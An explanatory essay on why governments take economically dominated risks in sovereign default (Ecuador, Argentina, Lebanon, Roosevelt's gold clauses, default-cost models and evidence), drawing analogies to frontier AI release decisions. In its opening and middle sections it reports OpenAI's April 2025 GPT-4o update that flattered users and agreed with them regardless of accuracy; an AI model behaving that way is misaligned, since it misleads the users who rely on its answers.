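# Why decision-makers take economically dominated risks, and what sovereign default teaches forecasters of the AI race

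## What it means for a risk to be economically dominated

A sovereign default is a government's failure to pay its debt on the agreed terms. This includes outright refusal and exchanges in which creditors accept, under pressure, new bonds worth less than the old ones. Economists have studied defaults closely since the early 1980s, mostly by asking when paying costs a country more than not paying. That approach poorly explains governments that default when they could comfortably have paid, or that keep paying long after default has become unavoidable and delay only adds to the damage. Both are economically dominated risks, meaning risky choices that an analysis of total costs and benefits ranks below an available alternative. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, may face a similar choice when they decide whether to release a system whose safety is in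 doubt.

An early example comes from the United States, where many bonds once carried gold clauses promising creditors payment in gold or its equivalent. In 1933 and 1934 Franklin Roosevelt's administration and Congress cancelled those clauses and raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce, so creditors received dollars worth about 59 per cent of the gold they had been promised. Some of Roosevelt's own advisers opposed these measures. Time magazine reported that Oliver Sprague, a Harvard economist and the Treasury's monetary adviser, quit "when dollar tinkering began". In *Rethinking sovereign default*, a review of three books, Gill counts the episode as a unilateral default, which Roosevelt defended on grounds of "economic and political security".

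The counterpart in AI would be unsafe deployment, which means releasing or using an AI system against the developer's own safety standard or the best available risk estimate. An example would be releasing a model that had failed the developer's own safety test. OpenAI came close to this in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, the formal evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update and withdrew it within days. No safety test had failed, but the company had overridden the unease of some of its testers, which is a weaker warning than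 a failed test.

### Sovereign debt and AI development: the basic facts

No bankruptcy court can sell a government's assets and divide the proceeds among its creditors, as one can with a company's. Governments borrow largely by selling bonds, and many poorer countries issue theirs under New York or English law. Martinez, Roch and colleagues (2022), in *Sovereign Debt*, a survey for the International Monetary Fund, explain that foreign law has limited force because most of a government's assets lie inside its own borders, where it will not let creditors take them. Courts do have some leverage over payments that cross borders. A New York ruling of 2011 barred Argentina from paying the creditors who had accepted a debt exchange unless it also paid those who had refused, and Argentina eventually settled. Otherwise the two sides bargain, which takes 12 months on average when talks start before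 a missed payment and 60 months when they start after one. Layna Mosley and Peter Rosendorff, writing in Good Authority, add that today's wider mix of lenders has made settlements harder to reach, even under the Common Framework, a procedure that the G20 group of large economies set up for poorer debtors. Ethiopia missed a bond payment in December 2023, and its bond exchange was still pending in October 2026 (Ncube, 2026, *Ethiopia Bond Exchange Trails 4 Peers*).

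Most governments nevertheless pay most of the time, because they want to borrow again and because a default can hurt banks, trade and ministers' careers. Lenders charge for the remaining doubt through the spread, the extra interest a government pays compared with a safe borrower. They may doubt its ability to pay, meaning whether it has the money or can raise it, or its willingness to pay, meaning whether it chooses to hand the money over. A recession or a fall in export prices reduces ability. An election or a coup can change willingness in either direction, even when the accounts stay the same. Euronews' *Venezuela plans biggest debt restructuring ever* (2026) describes how Venezuela, after years in default, took up a settlement once its leader, Nicolás Maduro, fell. Ability and willingness are hard to separate in practice, because a government can usually raise taxes or cut pensions a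 little further, and "cannot pay" often means that it judges the hardship to be more than voters will bear. Michael Tomz and Mark Wright, whose count Martinez and colleagues cite, found that 62 per cent of defaults came in years when output was below its trend, which leaves more than a third that came in other years.

Authority over frontier AI is more scattered. Executives at a handful of companies first decide whether to train or release a model. They also write the safety standard and run most of the tests. A board of directors can overrule or dismiss them, but its power has limits. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Investors seldom vote on a particular release, but they can refuse to fund the next generation of models. Governments can require tests and disclosure, restrict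 exports, and choose what to buy, but they also want the economic and military advantages that AI may bring.

No outside authority in either field reliably forces decision-makers to take the option an analyst would recommend. This resemblance is the reason for comparing the two fields, but whether the same causes operate in both still has to be tested. Economists can draw on more than 300 sovereign debt crises since 1815, whereas frontier AI has only a few years of history and no public market price, like a bond spread, that reflects the chance a developer will break its own rules.

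### Three grades of dominance

"Dominated" has strict meanings in decision theory and a looser one in arguments about policy. The table below compares repaying a debt with three inferior gambles, across three equally likely kinds of year. The figures are illustrative and show what each choice is worth to the country, in billions of dollars.

| Choice | Bad year | Middling year | Good year | Average |
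|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Statewise dominated gamble | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Stochastically dominated gamble | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Gamble with lower expected value only | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

The statewise dominated gamble is worth less than repaying whichever year arrives. No forecast could rescue it, because there is no state of the world in which it turns out to have been the better choice. (Strictly, option X statewise dominates option Y if X is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.)

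Stochastic dominance is subtler, because a dominated gamble can still do better in some years. The gamble in that row beats repaying in a bad year, by 5 to 2. But its results in ascending order are 1, 3 and 5, and each is lower than the matching result from repaying, which are 2, 4 and 6. Repaying gives the country at least as good a chance of reaching any sum x, and a better chance for some sums: P(X ≥ x) ≥ P(Y ≥ x) for every x, with a strict inequality for some x. Anyone who prefers more to less will therefore reject the gamble, provided that only the amount matters and not the kind of year in which it arrives. For debt, the kind of year can matter a good deal, because a billion dollars may do more good in a recession than in a boom. A default that saves money in bad years can therefore make sense as insurance even when it looks dominated in cash terms.

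The last gamble is worse only in expected value, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. It returns nothing in two cases out of three, and in the third it pays more than repaying could. A cautious person, who values each extra billion less than the one before, would turn it down. A person who needs at least 7 billion to survive would take it, because repaying never yields 7. All three gambles average 3, so reporting only averages hides the difference between a choice nobody could defend and one that is rational for someone in a particular position.

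Real disputes are mostly about expected value. In March 2020 Lebanon had to decide whether to pay $1.2 billion due on its bonds. Local banks wanted to pay to protect the country's reputation, while others, Daily Sabah reported, wanted to keep the central bank's shrinking reserves for imports such as wheat. The better choice depended on whether paying would bring new lending or only empty the reserves sooner. Critics of Roosevelt's devaluation were also arguing about likelihoods. They predicted a speculative boom followed by a disastrous depression, according to Federal Reserve History's *Roosevelt's Gold Program*. Most of the public seemed to think the devaluation was a good thing after the president told them it would end the Depression, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Victory in gold battle saved the New Deal*.

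*When Bad Things Happen to Good Sovereign Debt Contracts* (Porzecanski, 2010), a hostile account of Ecuador's 2008 default, shows how easily the country could have paid. Its external public debt was under 20 per cent of GDP, its central bank held $6.5 billion in reserves, and the two bonds it stopped servicing cost $331 million a year in interest, or 1.9 per cent of government revenue. The government then bought back nearly $3 billion of those bonds for around $900 million, a saving of some $2 billion. *The default of 2008 cost the country 9041 million* (Ecuador Times) reports a later estimate by a forum of 20 economists, among them former heads of the finance ministry and the central bank, who put the cost at $9,041 million because of the high interest on bonds that Ecuador had sold since 2014. That estimate depends on what rate Ecuador would otherwise have paid, and a country that had spent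 about 60 per cent of its history since 1826 in default was never going to borrow cheaply. The default was probably a bad bargain, but it was not statewise dominated, because if Ecuador had not needed to return to the bond market, it would have kept the saving.

A decision to release an AI model whose safety is in doubt usually has the same form. In most states of the world, nothing terrible happens and the developer does better than if it had waited, but in a few the harm is very large. Whether the release is dominated depends on the probability of those few states, which nobody can yet measure well, and on whose losses the analyst includes.

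### Why decision-makers choose it anyway

A cost-benefit analysis for a country adds up gains and losses that fall on different people, so its total may differ from the payoff to whoever makes the decision. The Lebanese banks that argued for repaying the government's bonds owned some of them. Demonstrators opposed repayment because they feared that lower reserves would further limit access to their savings, according to Oman Observer's *Crisis-hit Lebanon stumbles towards first debt default*. In an AI company, shareholders and staff collect much of the gain from an early release, while an accident could harm millions of people who own no shares. Decision-makers may also value things that the analyst leaves out. When Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, threatened to default, a leading banker quoted in Euromoney's *Ecuador* read the threat as a message to supporters that the poor come before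 debt. The Soviet government repudiated the Tsar's debts on principle in 1918, Gill notes, although foreign creditors would have been readier to deal with a government that pleaded poverty.

The decision-maker may also have a shorter time horizon than the country. Martinez and colleagues point out that a politician who cares mainly about their years in office will not fully count the later costs of debt. Ecuador saved money as soon as it defaulted, while the expensive borrowing came years later. Siobhan Morden, a debt strategist quoted in LatinFinance at the time, linked the default to a coming fall in oil revenue and a national election, and saw the government moving money from creditors to short-term political aims.

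Some decision-makers need a good outcome so much that they will accept a worse average for a chance at it. A finance minister who expects to lose office after any default, orderly or chaotic, has reason to hold out for a recovery even when the odds are poor. Economists call this gambling for redemption, or for resurrection, and it may explain why governments put off defaults that they cannot avoid. Senegal may be a recent example. Its government opposed any restructuring in February 2026 but entered a G20 process in September (Ncube, 2026, *Senegal Debt Restructuring Was Unthinkable in February. Now Dakar Wants It Fast*). In between, the president dismissed the government of Ousmane Sonko, and the new prime minister announced the plan to extend maturities and renegotiate interest rates, according to *Senegal Chooses to Reprofile Debt Rather Than Restructure* (2026), a Reuters summary. But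 the delay may have had other causes. At least 54 lawmakers from Sonko's party still objected to renegotiation in September (Boechat, 2026, *Senegal PM Defends IMF Talks as Lawmakers Challenge Debt Restructuring Plan*), which suggests that some of the resistance came from conviction.

The payoff table also treats the value of repaying as fixed, but in a debt crisis it depends on what lenders and other debtors do. If lenders come to expect a default, they demand higher interest, which makes repaying more expensive and can bring about the default they feared. France suffered few financial consequences when it defaulted on its war debts to the United States in 1932, which helped Britain decide to stop paying its own. The benefit of waiting for an AI developer likewise depends on whether a rival will soon release a similar system. Racing means developing AI faster than one would if rivals had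 to keep the same pace. Formal models of such races show when each competitor gains by cutting safety, even though an accident would harm them all.

Finally, people make mistakes. In April and May 1979 the US Treasury accidentally failed to pay some holders of its maturing securities on time, and nobody gained from it. Congress had been slow to raise the legal limit on federal debt, the number of small investors had grown sharply, and the Treasury had operational problems.

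### Telling error from self-interest

The most direct evidence is a record of what the decision-makers believed at the time. If an internal forecast predicted the loss and they privately accepted the forecast, they were not mistaken about the consequences. A warning alone is weaker evidence. Roosevelt, for example, knew that Sprague disagreed but may sincerely have thought him wrong. Actions that make sense only if the decision-maker held a particular belief are stronger evidence than a warning. Ecuador's government never claimed that paying the bonds was a hardship, and it reportedly began buying them through a local bank after its own decision to default had driven down the price. Porzecanski notes that the government neither confirmed nor denied those purchases. If the reports are right, the government understood the consequences of its default.

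When outsiders can't see how a decision was made, looking at a series of cases may help distinguish honest mistakes from self-interest. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, with some models released too early and others held back for no good reason, and they should become rarer once someone points them out. Self-interested choices should tend to benefit the decision-maker, cluster around elections or funding rounds, and continue after the facts are known.

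Both kinds of evidence are hard to apply when a company never ran the relevant test. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet the company had no deployment evaluation that tracked it. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes employees who later spoke of unintended effects and too little nuance in the use of customer feedback. Their accounts and the quick withdrawal of the new version suggest a mistake. But the company did measure whether users liked that version, which affects its revenue, and did not measure a flaw that would mainly harm those users. An organisation can overlook a danger by accident or because looking for it would delay a launch. A single omission doesn't show which happened, and OpenAI's choice of tests for later models is better evidence than its explanation of this one.

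## The default decision as a cost-benefit calculation

Economists usually begin with a model in which one government acts for the whole country, understands the consequences of repaying and of defaulting, and picks whichever is better. Because the model rules out mistakes and conflicts of interest, the government never takes an economically dominated risk. The model is still a useful benchmark because it identifies the costs and benefits that an analyst has to estimate before calling a real default dominated.

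### The value of repaying and the value of defaulting

Tomz and Wright (2013), in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, set out the standard version. Each year the government arrives with a debt b and observes s, the state of the economy, which determines the country's income and its prospects. It then chooses the larger of two values:

V(b,s) = max{V_R(b,s), V_D(s)}

V_R is the value of repaying and V_D the value of defaulting. Both measure the country's well-being from this year onwards. V_D does not depend on b, because default in this model cancels the whole debt.

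The value of repaying is

V_R(b,s) = max { u(c) + β E[V(b′,s′)] }, subject to c ≤ y(s) + q(b′,s)b′ − b

Here c is what the country consumes this year, and u(c) is the well-being it gets from that. Consumption cannot exceed income, y(s), plus the money raised from new bonds, minus the old debt. The new bonds promise b′ next year and sell for q per dollar promised. The government chooses c and b′ to maximize the total. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on next year's well-being relative to this year's. E is the average over next year's possible states, s′. V appears again inside the brackets because the government will face the same choice next year.

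The value of defaulting is

V_D(s) = u(y(s)(1 − γ(s))) + β E[p V(0,s′) + (1 − p) V_D(s′)]

A country in default repays nothing and cannot borrow, so it can spend only its income. It also loses a fraction γ(s) of that income, which represents other damage the default may do, such as to banks and trade. With probability p, lenders return the following year and the country starts again without debt. Otherwise it stays in default.

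Lenders set the bond price at q(b′,s) = (1 − π(b′,s))/(1 + r), where r is the safe interest rate and π is the chance of a default next year. The more likely they think a default is, the less they pay for the same promised repayment, which creates the spread.

Suppose, for example, that a country earns $100 billion a year and owes $15 billion. Let β be 0.95, and let p be 0.25, so that a default shuts the country out of credit for four years on average. Default also costs the country 5 per cent of output in each of those years. To simplify the arithmetic, let u(c) = c, so that well-being is measured in billions of dollars, and let lenders discount the future at the same rate as the government.

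Without debt, the country's present and future income would be worth 100/(1 − 0.95), or $2,000 billion. Repaying reduces that value by $15 billion, whether the government pays now or borrows and pays later with interest. Defaulting costs $5 billion this year, and there is a 75 per cent chance the country will still be in default next year and face the same loss again. The total loss L therefore solves L = 5 + 0.95 × 0.75 × L, which gives $17.4 billion. The government repays, because $15 billion is less than $17.4 billion.

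Now suppose that a one-year slump cuts income to $90 billion, and that a default does no further damage to output while the slump lasts. The loss from default then excludes this year's $5 billion and falls to $12.4 billion, which is less than the debt.

| Kind of year | Value of repaying ($ billion) | Value of defaulting ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 1,985.0 | 1,982.6 | Repay |
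| One-year slump | 1,975.0 | 1,977.6 | Default |

The country could find $15 billion in either year, so the government's willingness to pay is what changed. In the full model, utility u(c) flattens as consumption c rises, so giving up a billion dollars to repay debt is even more painful in a slump.

### Can exclusion from credit support debt?

Only the lost output deters default in this example. A country that values every billion equally gains nothing from spreading its spending evenly over time, so losing access to credit would not hurt it. Early theory assumed that this loss would hurt countries a great deal.

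Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, describe a country whose income alternates between high and low. It borrows in bad years and repays in good ones, so it consumes more evenly than it earns. If it refuses to repay, lenders never lend to it again, and its consumption then swings as much as its income. The gain from refusing grows with the size of the debt, so each country has a debt ceiling above which lending is unsafe.

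The calculation has some surprising implications. A country with a volatile income can be a better credit risk than one with a stable income, because it needs future loans more. This holds only up to a point, since volatility also makes a long run of bad years more likely. A country that expects to borrow only once should get no loan, because it will repudiate the debt as soon as it owes more than it can newly borrow. Charging past defaulters a higher interest rate does not by itself deter default, since a government that intends to default again will not pay the higher rate.

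Eaton and Gersovitz saw that a country that defaulted might protect itself in other ways, by holding reserves abroad or building irrigation dams to guard against crop failure. They thought these options were limited, partly because creditors could confiscate foreign assets, as banks had recently done with Iranian balances.

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*, proved that if a defaulter can still save abroad on ordinary terms, a reputation for repayment cannot support lending to it. Suppose a country borrows $10 billion in every bad year and repays $10.5 billion in every good one. In a good year it could default and put the $10.5 billion into a foreign account at 5 per cent interest. By the next bad year the account holds just over $11 billion, so the country can withdraw $10 billion instead of borrowing it and have about $1 billion left. In the next good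 year it deposits $10.5 billion again. It spends the same amount each year as it would have if it had kept repaying, and its balance keeps growing. Lenders can foresee this, so they never make the first loan. If income is unpredictable, the country also needs to buy contracts abroad that pay out in bad years, like insurance. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lenders to small countries must depend on direct sanctions.

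Arellano (2008), in *Default Risk and Income Fluctuations in Emerging Economies*, mentions two attempts by other economists to get round the theorem. Kenneth Kletzer and Brian Wright showed that lending can survive if lenders can break their promises too. Manuel Amador argued that short-sighted governments facing political shocks can also sustain lending. Even so, in models fitted to real data, reputation adds little to the amount of debt a country can support. Gelpern and Panizza (2022), in *Enough Potential Repudiation*, report a standard calibration in which the loss of output alone supports debt worth 53 per cent of a quarter's output, or about 13 per cent of a year's. Adding the effect of reputation raises the quarterly figure only to 59 per cent. There is similar reason to doubt that concern for their reputation will hold AI developers to their safety commitments.

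### Output costs and the assumptions behind them

Because the threat of exclusion from credit can support so little debt, models of default rely heavily on γ, the share of output that a default destroys. Arellano fitted the best known of these models to Argentina, which defaulted in December 2001 on $100 billion of external debt, equal to 37 per cent of its GDP.

Her government is also benevolent, but she models the output cost of default as a cap at 96.9 per cent of the country's average output. The cap costs nothing in a slump, when output is already below it, but a lot in a boom. She defends the assumption by pointing to private credit, which firms need in order to expand when business is good. In the 13 quarters that Argentina spent in default, private credit was 53 per cent of what it had been in the 13 quarters before.

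This shape strongly affects the decision. The government in Arellano's model defaults on any debt larger than 2 per cent of average output when output is 5 per cent below trend, but repays debts of up to 21 per cent when output is 5 per cent above trend. Her simulations also reproduce how Argentina's consumption and interest rates moved over the business cycle, although the average spread is 3.6 percentage points, compared with 10.25 in the data.

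Figures like these are a poor guide to whether Argentina's default was wise. Arellano chose the cap, the discount factor and the chance of returning to credit markets so that her simulated country would match Argentina's debt payments, trade balance and rate of about three defaults a century. In effect she inferred the cost of default from how often Argentina defaulted, assuming that its government defaulted only when doing so was best for the country. Testing that assumption requires measuring the cost in some other way.

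### What defaults have cost

In *The Costs of Sovereign Default*, Borensztein and Panizza (2008) looked for costs in growth, borrowing terms, trade and banking. They first compared growth per person in default years and other years, using data on up to 83 countries from 1972 to 2000 and controlling for investment, schooling, openness to trade, banking crises and several other influences. Growth was 1.2 percentage points lower in default years. When they separated out the first year of default, growth was 2.6 points lower in that year, and they found no clear effect in later years.

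They describe the damage to growth as short-lived, but the lost output may not come back. An economy that shrinks by an extra 2.6 per cent stays that much smaller than it would have been unless it later grows faster than usual.

Lenders seem to forget defaults fairly quickly. In a sample of up to 31 emerging economies from 1997 to 2004, Borensztein and Panizza found that spreads were 4 percentage points higher in the year after a default. The estimate for the second year was 2.5 points, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and later effects were small. Credit ratings between 1999 and 2002 reflected only defaults since 1995. Tomz and Wright report somewhat harsher penalties. In one study they survey, Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch found that defaulters paid 3 to 4 points more on average, and over 5 points more if they had imposed large losses on creditors. By another measure, half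 of all defaulters still lacked normal access to credit seven years after the default ended, but half of those that had suffered a natural disaster regained it within three. Lenders may be more forgiving when a country could hardly have avoided default.

Trade also falls after a default, though apparently not because creditors punish the defaulter. Andrew Rose found that trade between a debtor and its creditors was about 8 per cent a year lower for 15 years after the debtor renegotiated loans from other governments. If retaliation had caused the fall, the creditors' own trade with the debtor should have dropped the most, but Tomz and Wright cite evidence that the debtor's trade with other countries dropped further. Borensztein and Panizza tested whether trade falls because exporters lose the credit they need to ship goods, and found that controlling for trade credit did not change the link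 between default and trade.

The evidence on banks is more striking. Across 149 countries from 1975 to 2000, the chance of a banking crisis in a given year was 2.9 per cent, but it was 14 per cent in the year of a default or the year after. A banking crisis raised the chance of a default by only 2 percentage points, which could have been luck. This suggests that defaults cause banking crises more often than the reverse, as one would expect where banks hold a lot of government bonds. Yet industries that depend on outside finance did not suffer more than others after a default, which counts against the idea that a shortage of bank lending does the damage. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, a broader review by Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, likewise found more support for costs at home than for sanctions or exclusion from foreign markets. Borensztein and Panizza also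 found a heavy political cost, but it falls on ministers and governing parties and so should not be counted as a cost to the country.

### Do defaults cause recessions, or recessions defaults?

All these figures come from comparing countries that defaulted with countries that did not, or with the same countries in calmer years. But governments tend to default after a shock, such as a fall in export prices or a sudden withdrawal of foreign investment, that both shrinks the economy and leaves the government short of money.

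Levy-Yeyati and Panizza (2006), in *The Elusive Costs of Sovereign Defaults*, used quarterly figures for 20 defaults in emerging economies to try to establish the order of events. Annual figures can mislead because they average over the year. Suppose output is 100 for three quarters, drops to 88 in the fourth, when the government defaults, and then rises to 89, 90, 91 and 92 over the next four. The annual average falls by almost 7 per cent in the second year, even though output rose in every quarter of that year. Similarly, Argentina's annual GDP fell by 12 per cent in 2002, although the economy had started to grow again early that year.

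In their quarterly data, growth was 2.9 percentage points below normal in the quarter before a default and 2.8 points below normal in the quarter of the default. They found no sign of below-normal growth in the quarters that followed. On average, output reached its lowest point in the quarter of the default and then recovered. Unemployment rose before the default and began to fall in the quarter it occurred.

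Deep recessions tend to be followed by strong recoveries, and the recessions before defaults were unusually deep, so Levy-Yeyati and Panizza do not conclude that default is good for growth. They also do not conclude that default has no cost, because investors and depositors who see one coming may pull their money out months ahead, and much of the damage may come before the default itself. Once that damage is done, a government has little to gain by holding out, which on this reading means that many defaults come too late.

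Tomz and Wright raise a different objection. They doubt that bad times explain defaults as well as the model implies. In models like Arellano's, governments default almost only when output is below trend, and the average gap is more than 8 per cent. In Tomz and Wright's data on 175 borrowers between 1820 and 2005, only about 60 per cent of defaults happened when output was below trend, and the average gap was 1.6 per cent. If output were unrelated to default, one might expect a share of around 50 per cent.

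Measurement may be part of the explanation. Tomz and Wright note that annual figures can hide a short, sharp fall in output, and that export earnings or tax revenue may be a better gauge of bad times than GDP. They also acknowledge that researchers using other methods have found much larger falls. Even so, their count is consistent with political causes that the standard model omits.

More recent work points towards larger and longer-lasting costs. *Sovereign Debt Tolerance with Potentially Permanent Costs of Default* (Chamon and Roldán, 2023) summarises two such estimates. Tamon Asonuma and colleagues found that GDP was still 4 per cent below its earlier trend five years after a default, but that the losses were mild and temporary when governments restructured before missing a payment. Farah-Yacoub and colleagues, who studied social as well as economic costs, compared each defaulter with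 a weighted blend of other countries chosen to resemble it. They found a cumulative gap of 8.4 percentage points within three years, and substantial damage even after a decade.

Neither method establishes cause. Governments that restructure early may be in less trouble than those that miss payments. A blend of other countries that matches a defaulter's past still cannot reproduce a shock that hit only the defaulter. The trend before a default may also have been unsustainable, especially if heavy borrowing was driving it.

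Borensztein and Panizza tried to separate the effect of default from the effect of the conditions that lead to it. They estimated how likely each country was to default, given its circumstances, then split each default into a predictable and an unpredictable part. The predictable part was associated with growth 1.4 percentage points lower, and the unpredictable part with growth about 1 point lower. The second result suggests that default itself does some harm, but the unpredictable part includes everything that the government knew and the researchers did not, such as a coming collapse in tax revenue.

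Selection adds a bias in the other direction. If governments weigh the costs at all, those that expect a ruinous default will keep paying, so the defaults economists observe will be the less damaging ones. The average cost of past defaults would then understate what a default would cost a country that has so far avoided one. Gelpern and Panizza conclude that empirical researchers have yet to establish that default causes a fall in output, so modellers have to assume it.

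### When is a default dominated?

The example of the country that owes $15 billion shows how much this dispute matters. The table uses the normal year again and varies the cost of default. It also varies the government's gain, because real defaults seldom cancel the whole debt. Tomz and Wright report that creditors lose a little under 40 per cent on average, and that the median country leaves default with a higher ratio of debt to GDP than it had when it entered.

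| Assumed cost of default | Loss to the country ($ billion) | Better choice if default cancels all $15 billion | Better choice if it cancels 40 per cent ($6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond damage already done | 0 | Default | Default |
| 2.6 per cent of output until lenders return | 9.0 | Default | Repay |
| 5 per cent of output until lenders return | 17.4 | Repay | Repay |
| 2.6 per cent of output permanently | 52.0 | Repay | Repay |

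How long the loss lasts matters more than its size in the first year. An output loss of 2.6 per cent costs the country $9 billion if it ends when lenders return and $52 billion if it never ends. Economists cannot yet say which figure is closer to the truth. Some countries in Chamon and Roldán's data returned to their old path within a few years of restructuring, others stayed far below it for the whole period, and a few grew faster than before.

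An analyst who calls a default dominated is therefore relying on one estimate of its cost, and another credible estimate may reverse the conclusion. Adam and Grill argue that default can remain the best policy even at the highest costs the evidence plausibly supports. The same problem arises with governments that seem to repay for too long. Chamon and Roldán model a government that does not know whether the damage from default would be permanent and wants a policy that still works if it is. This government tolerates more debt than it would if it knew the damage would pass. An analyst who assumes the damage is temporary would mistake its caution for an error. Analysts can most safely call a choice dominated when it is worse than an alternative at every plausible cost of default, as it would be if a government kept draining its reserves after everyone, including its own ministers, had come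 to regard default as certain.

### Making default more expensive

Governments can also partly choose how costly default will be, through the law that governs their bonds and the lenders they borrow from. Niermann (2025), in *Can bond vigilantes be reassured by a higher economic cost of default?*, studied what happens when that cost rises, using 23 US court rulings in creditors' lawsuits against Argentina. The rulings changed what creditors could do to any government that had borrowed under the same law, so he examined how they moved the dollar bonds of Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Peru. From daily bond prices, he estimated both the likelihood of default and the share of their money that investors expected to recover. When a ruling raised the expected recovery by 1 per cent, the expected likelihood of default within a year fell by 0.46 per cent.

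This design separates cause from correlation better than most, because a recession in Peru does not influence how a New York judge rules on Argentina. But it measures investors' expectations and uses the recovery rate as a proxy for the harm that lawsuits would do to the debtor's economy, so it cannot show how large that harm is.

Niermann explains the result with a model in which investors' fear of default can cause one. In the running example, suppose lenders panicked and refused new loans, so the country had to pay the $15 billion at once and abandon half-built projects worth another $4 billion. Repaying would then cost $19 billion and defaulting $17.4 billion, so the government would default, as the lenders feared. If default cost 6 per cent of output a year instead of 5, defaulting would cost $20.9 billion. The government would then repay even in a panic, so lenders would have no reason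 to panic.

In the one-year slump, however, the government would still default, by a narrow margin, and the country would lose $14.9 billion instead of $12.4 billion. In Niermann's model, too, a harsher penalty makes some crises worse. It removes those that fear alone creates but makes the rest more severe. The court rulings do not test the model's prediction of greater severity. Niermann also finds that a short-sighted government hit by repeated shocks keeps adding debt and turning to more punitive creditors instead of cutting its spending, until it is highly exposed to a crisis that investor confidence cannot prevent. By then, the ministers who agreed to the creditors' terms may no longer be in office.

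## Who decides, who pays and how long they stay in office

The standard model treats a government as if it were the whole country, bearing all the losses from its choices and never leaving office. Real governments depend on particular groups of supporters, and many ministers expect to leave office before the last bond falls due. Either fact can lead a government to take an economically dominated risk even when it fully understands what that will do to the country.

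### Costs that fall on different people

Suppose a government could repay its debt only by ending a subsidy that goes to its supporters. Repaying would cost the country $5 billion, all borne by those supporters. Defaulting would cost $8 billion, mostly through lost trade and more expensive credit for firms, but the supporters would bear only $3 billion of that.

| Choice | Cost to the government's supporters ($ billion) | Cost to everyone else ($ billion) | Cost to the country ($ billion) |
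|---|---|---|---|
| Repay | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Default | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The country should repay, but a government that counts only its supporters' losses will default. So will a government that gives other people's losses a small enough weight. If that weight is w, compared with 1 for its supporters' losses, default costs the government 3 + 5w, and it defaults whenever w is below 0.4. It would therefore still default if it cared a third as much about other people as about its supporters.

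Uneven costs lead to a bad choice only when something prevents the losers from paying the winners to accept a better one. Suppose a default would save the supporters $2 billion and cost everyone else $5 billion. If the opponents paid $3 billion towards the subsidy and the government repaid the debt, both groups would be better off than after a default. That deal could fail because the opponents may be able to move their money abroad or block the necessary tax in parliament, and because the supporters can't be sure that the next government will keep to it.

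Food subsidies are a good example because they benefit city dwellers, who can fill the streets of a capital within hours if the subsidies end. An autocrat who is short of money can cut the subsidies and risk a revolt now, or stop paying foreign creditors and face higher borrowing costs for years. Ballard-Rosa (2016) argues in *Hungry for Change* that autocrats who fear for their survival may prefer to default. *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Default*, also by Ballard-Rosa, opens with Egypt, where the World Bank wanted costly food subsidies removed in return for new loans. In January 1977 President Anwar Sadat announced the end of subsidies on flour, rice, cooking oil and other basic goods. Prices soared, dozens of people died in riots, and Sadat restored the subsidies within days.

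If fear of revolt explains which governments default, the pattern should be different where people can vote. *Political Survival, Mass Politics, and Sovereign Default* (Ballard-Rosa, 2020) argues that city dwellers have the advantage in protest, while rural people are often the swing voters in elections. Farmers also want high food prices, while city dwellers want low ones. *Regime-Contingent Biases and Sovereign Default, 1960–2009* (Ballard-Rosa, 2020) finds the expected pattern in about 50 years of data. Default was more likely among autocracies that were more urban or imported food, and among democracies that were more rural or exported food.

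This contrast is more persuasive than either half would be alone, because jumps in world food prices do not easily explain why the pattern reverses. Such jumps could push the government of any food-importing country towards default, whoever its supporters were, but they should hit importers under both systems.

How far a group can push its losses onto others also depends on a country's institutions. Qian and Roch (2024), in *Why do some countries default more often than others?*, model a government made up of several powerful groups, such as provinces, labour unions or state-owned companies. Where institutions are weak, each group decides how much to borrow and whether to repay its own part of the debt. If a single group refuses to repay, the central government defaults and the whole country loses access to credit. The groups also borrow too much beforehand, because each ignores how its new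 borrowing raises the interest rate for the others.

Argentina in the 1980s came close to this description. Provinces and other local authorities accounted for about half of public spending. The law on sharing tax revenue expired in 1984, and for the next three years each province negotiated its own share with the federal government. The public deficit had already passed 15 per cent of GDP in 1981–83, with local governments contributing 5.2 points and public enterprises 5.9. Argentina defaulted in 1982 and again in 1989.

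Qian and Roch tested the idea more widely by comparing about 90 countries between 1960 and 2008. They measured polarization by how far apart the three largest governing parties were on a left–right scale, giving more weight to parties with more votes in the legislature. Their preferred measure of institutions was a five-point scale of how well a country regulates political participation, which they used as a proxy for interest groups' influence over policy.

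Polarization alone had almost no correlation with default (0.01). It mattered only where institutions were weak. At the lowest level of regulation in the sample, a one-standard-deviation increase in polarization was associated with about 1.5 more defaults per century, compared with an average of 3.5. At the highest level, the estimated effect was slightly negative.

These results are only suggestive, because each country supplies one observation and a default may itself damage institutions. When Qian and Roch replaced their preferred measure with investors' ratings of institutions, the interaction with polarization was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although it became clear when they excluded Latin America.

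### When supporters want the government to pay

Uneven costs can also keep a government paying for too long. Suppose default would cost the country $5 billion, all borne by banks and savers whose support the government needs, and repaying would cost $8 billion, of which they would bear $3 billion. The government repays because its supporters lose less that way, although the country would do better to default. *The Politics of Sovereign Defaults* (Hatchondo and Martinez, 2010), a survey of the field, describes a branch of theory in which governments repay because it suits powerful people at home.

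*The Political Economy of Sovereign Default* points out that many governments have defaulted on fairly small debts while others have gone on paying very large ones. This is an old puzzle, and it is hard to explain with a model that assumes a single national interest. It is less surprising if some governments depend on people who own bonds and others on people who don't.

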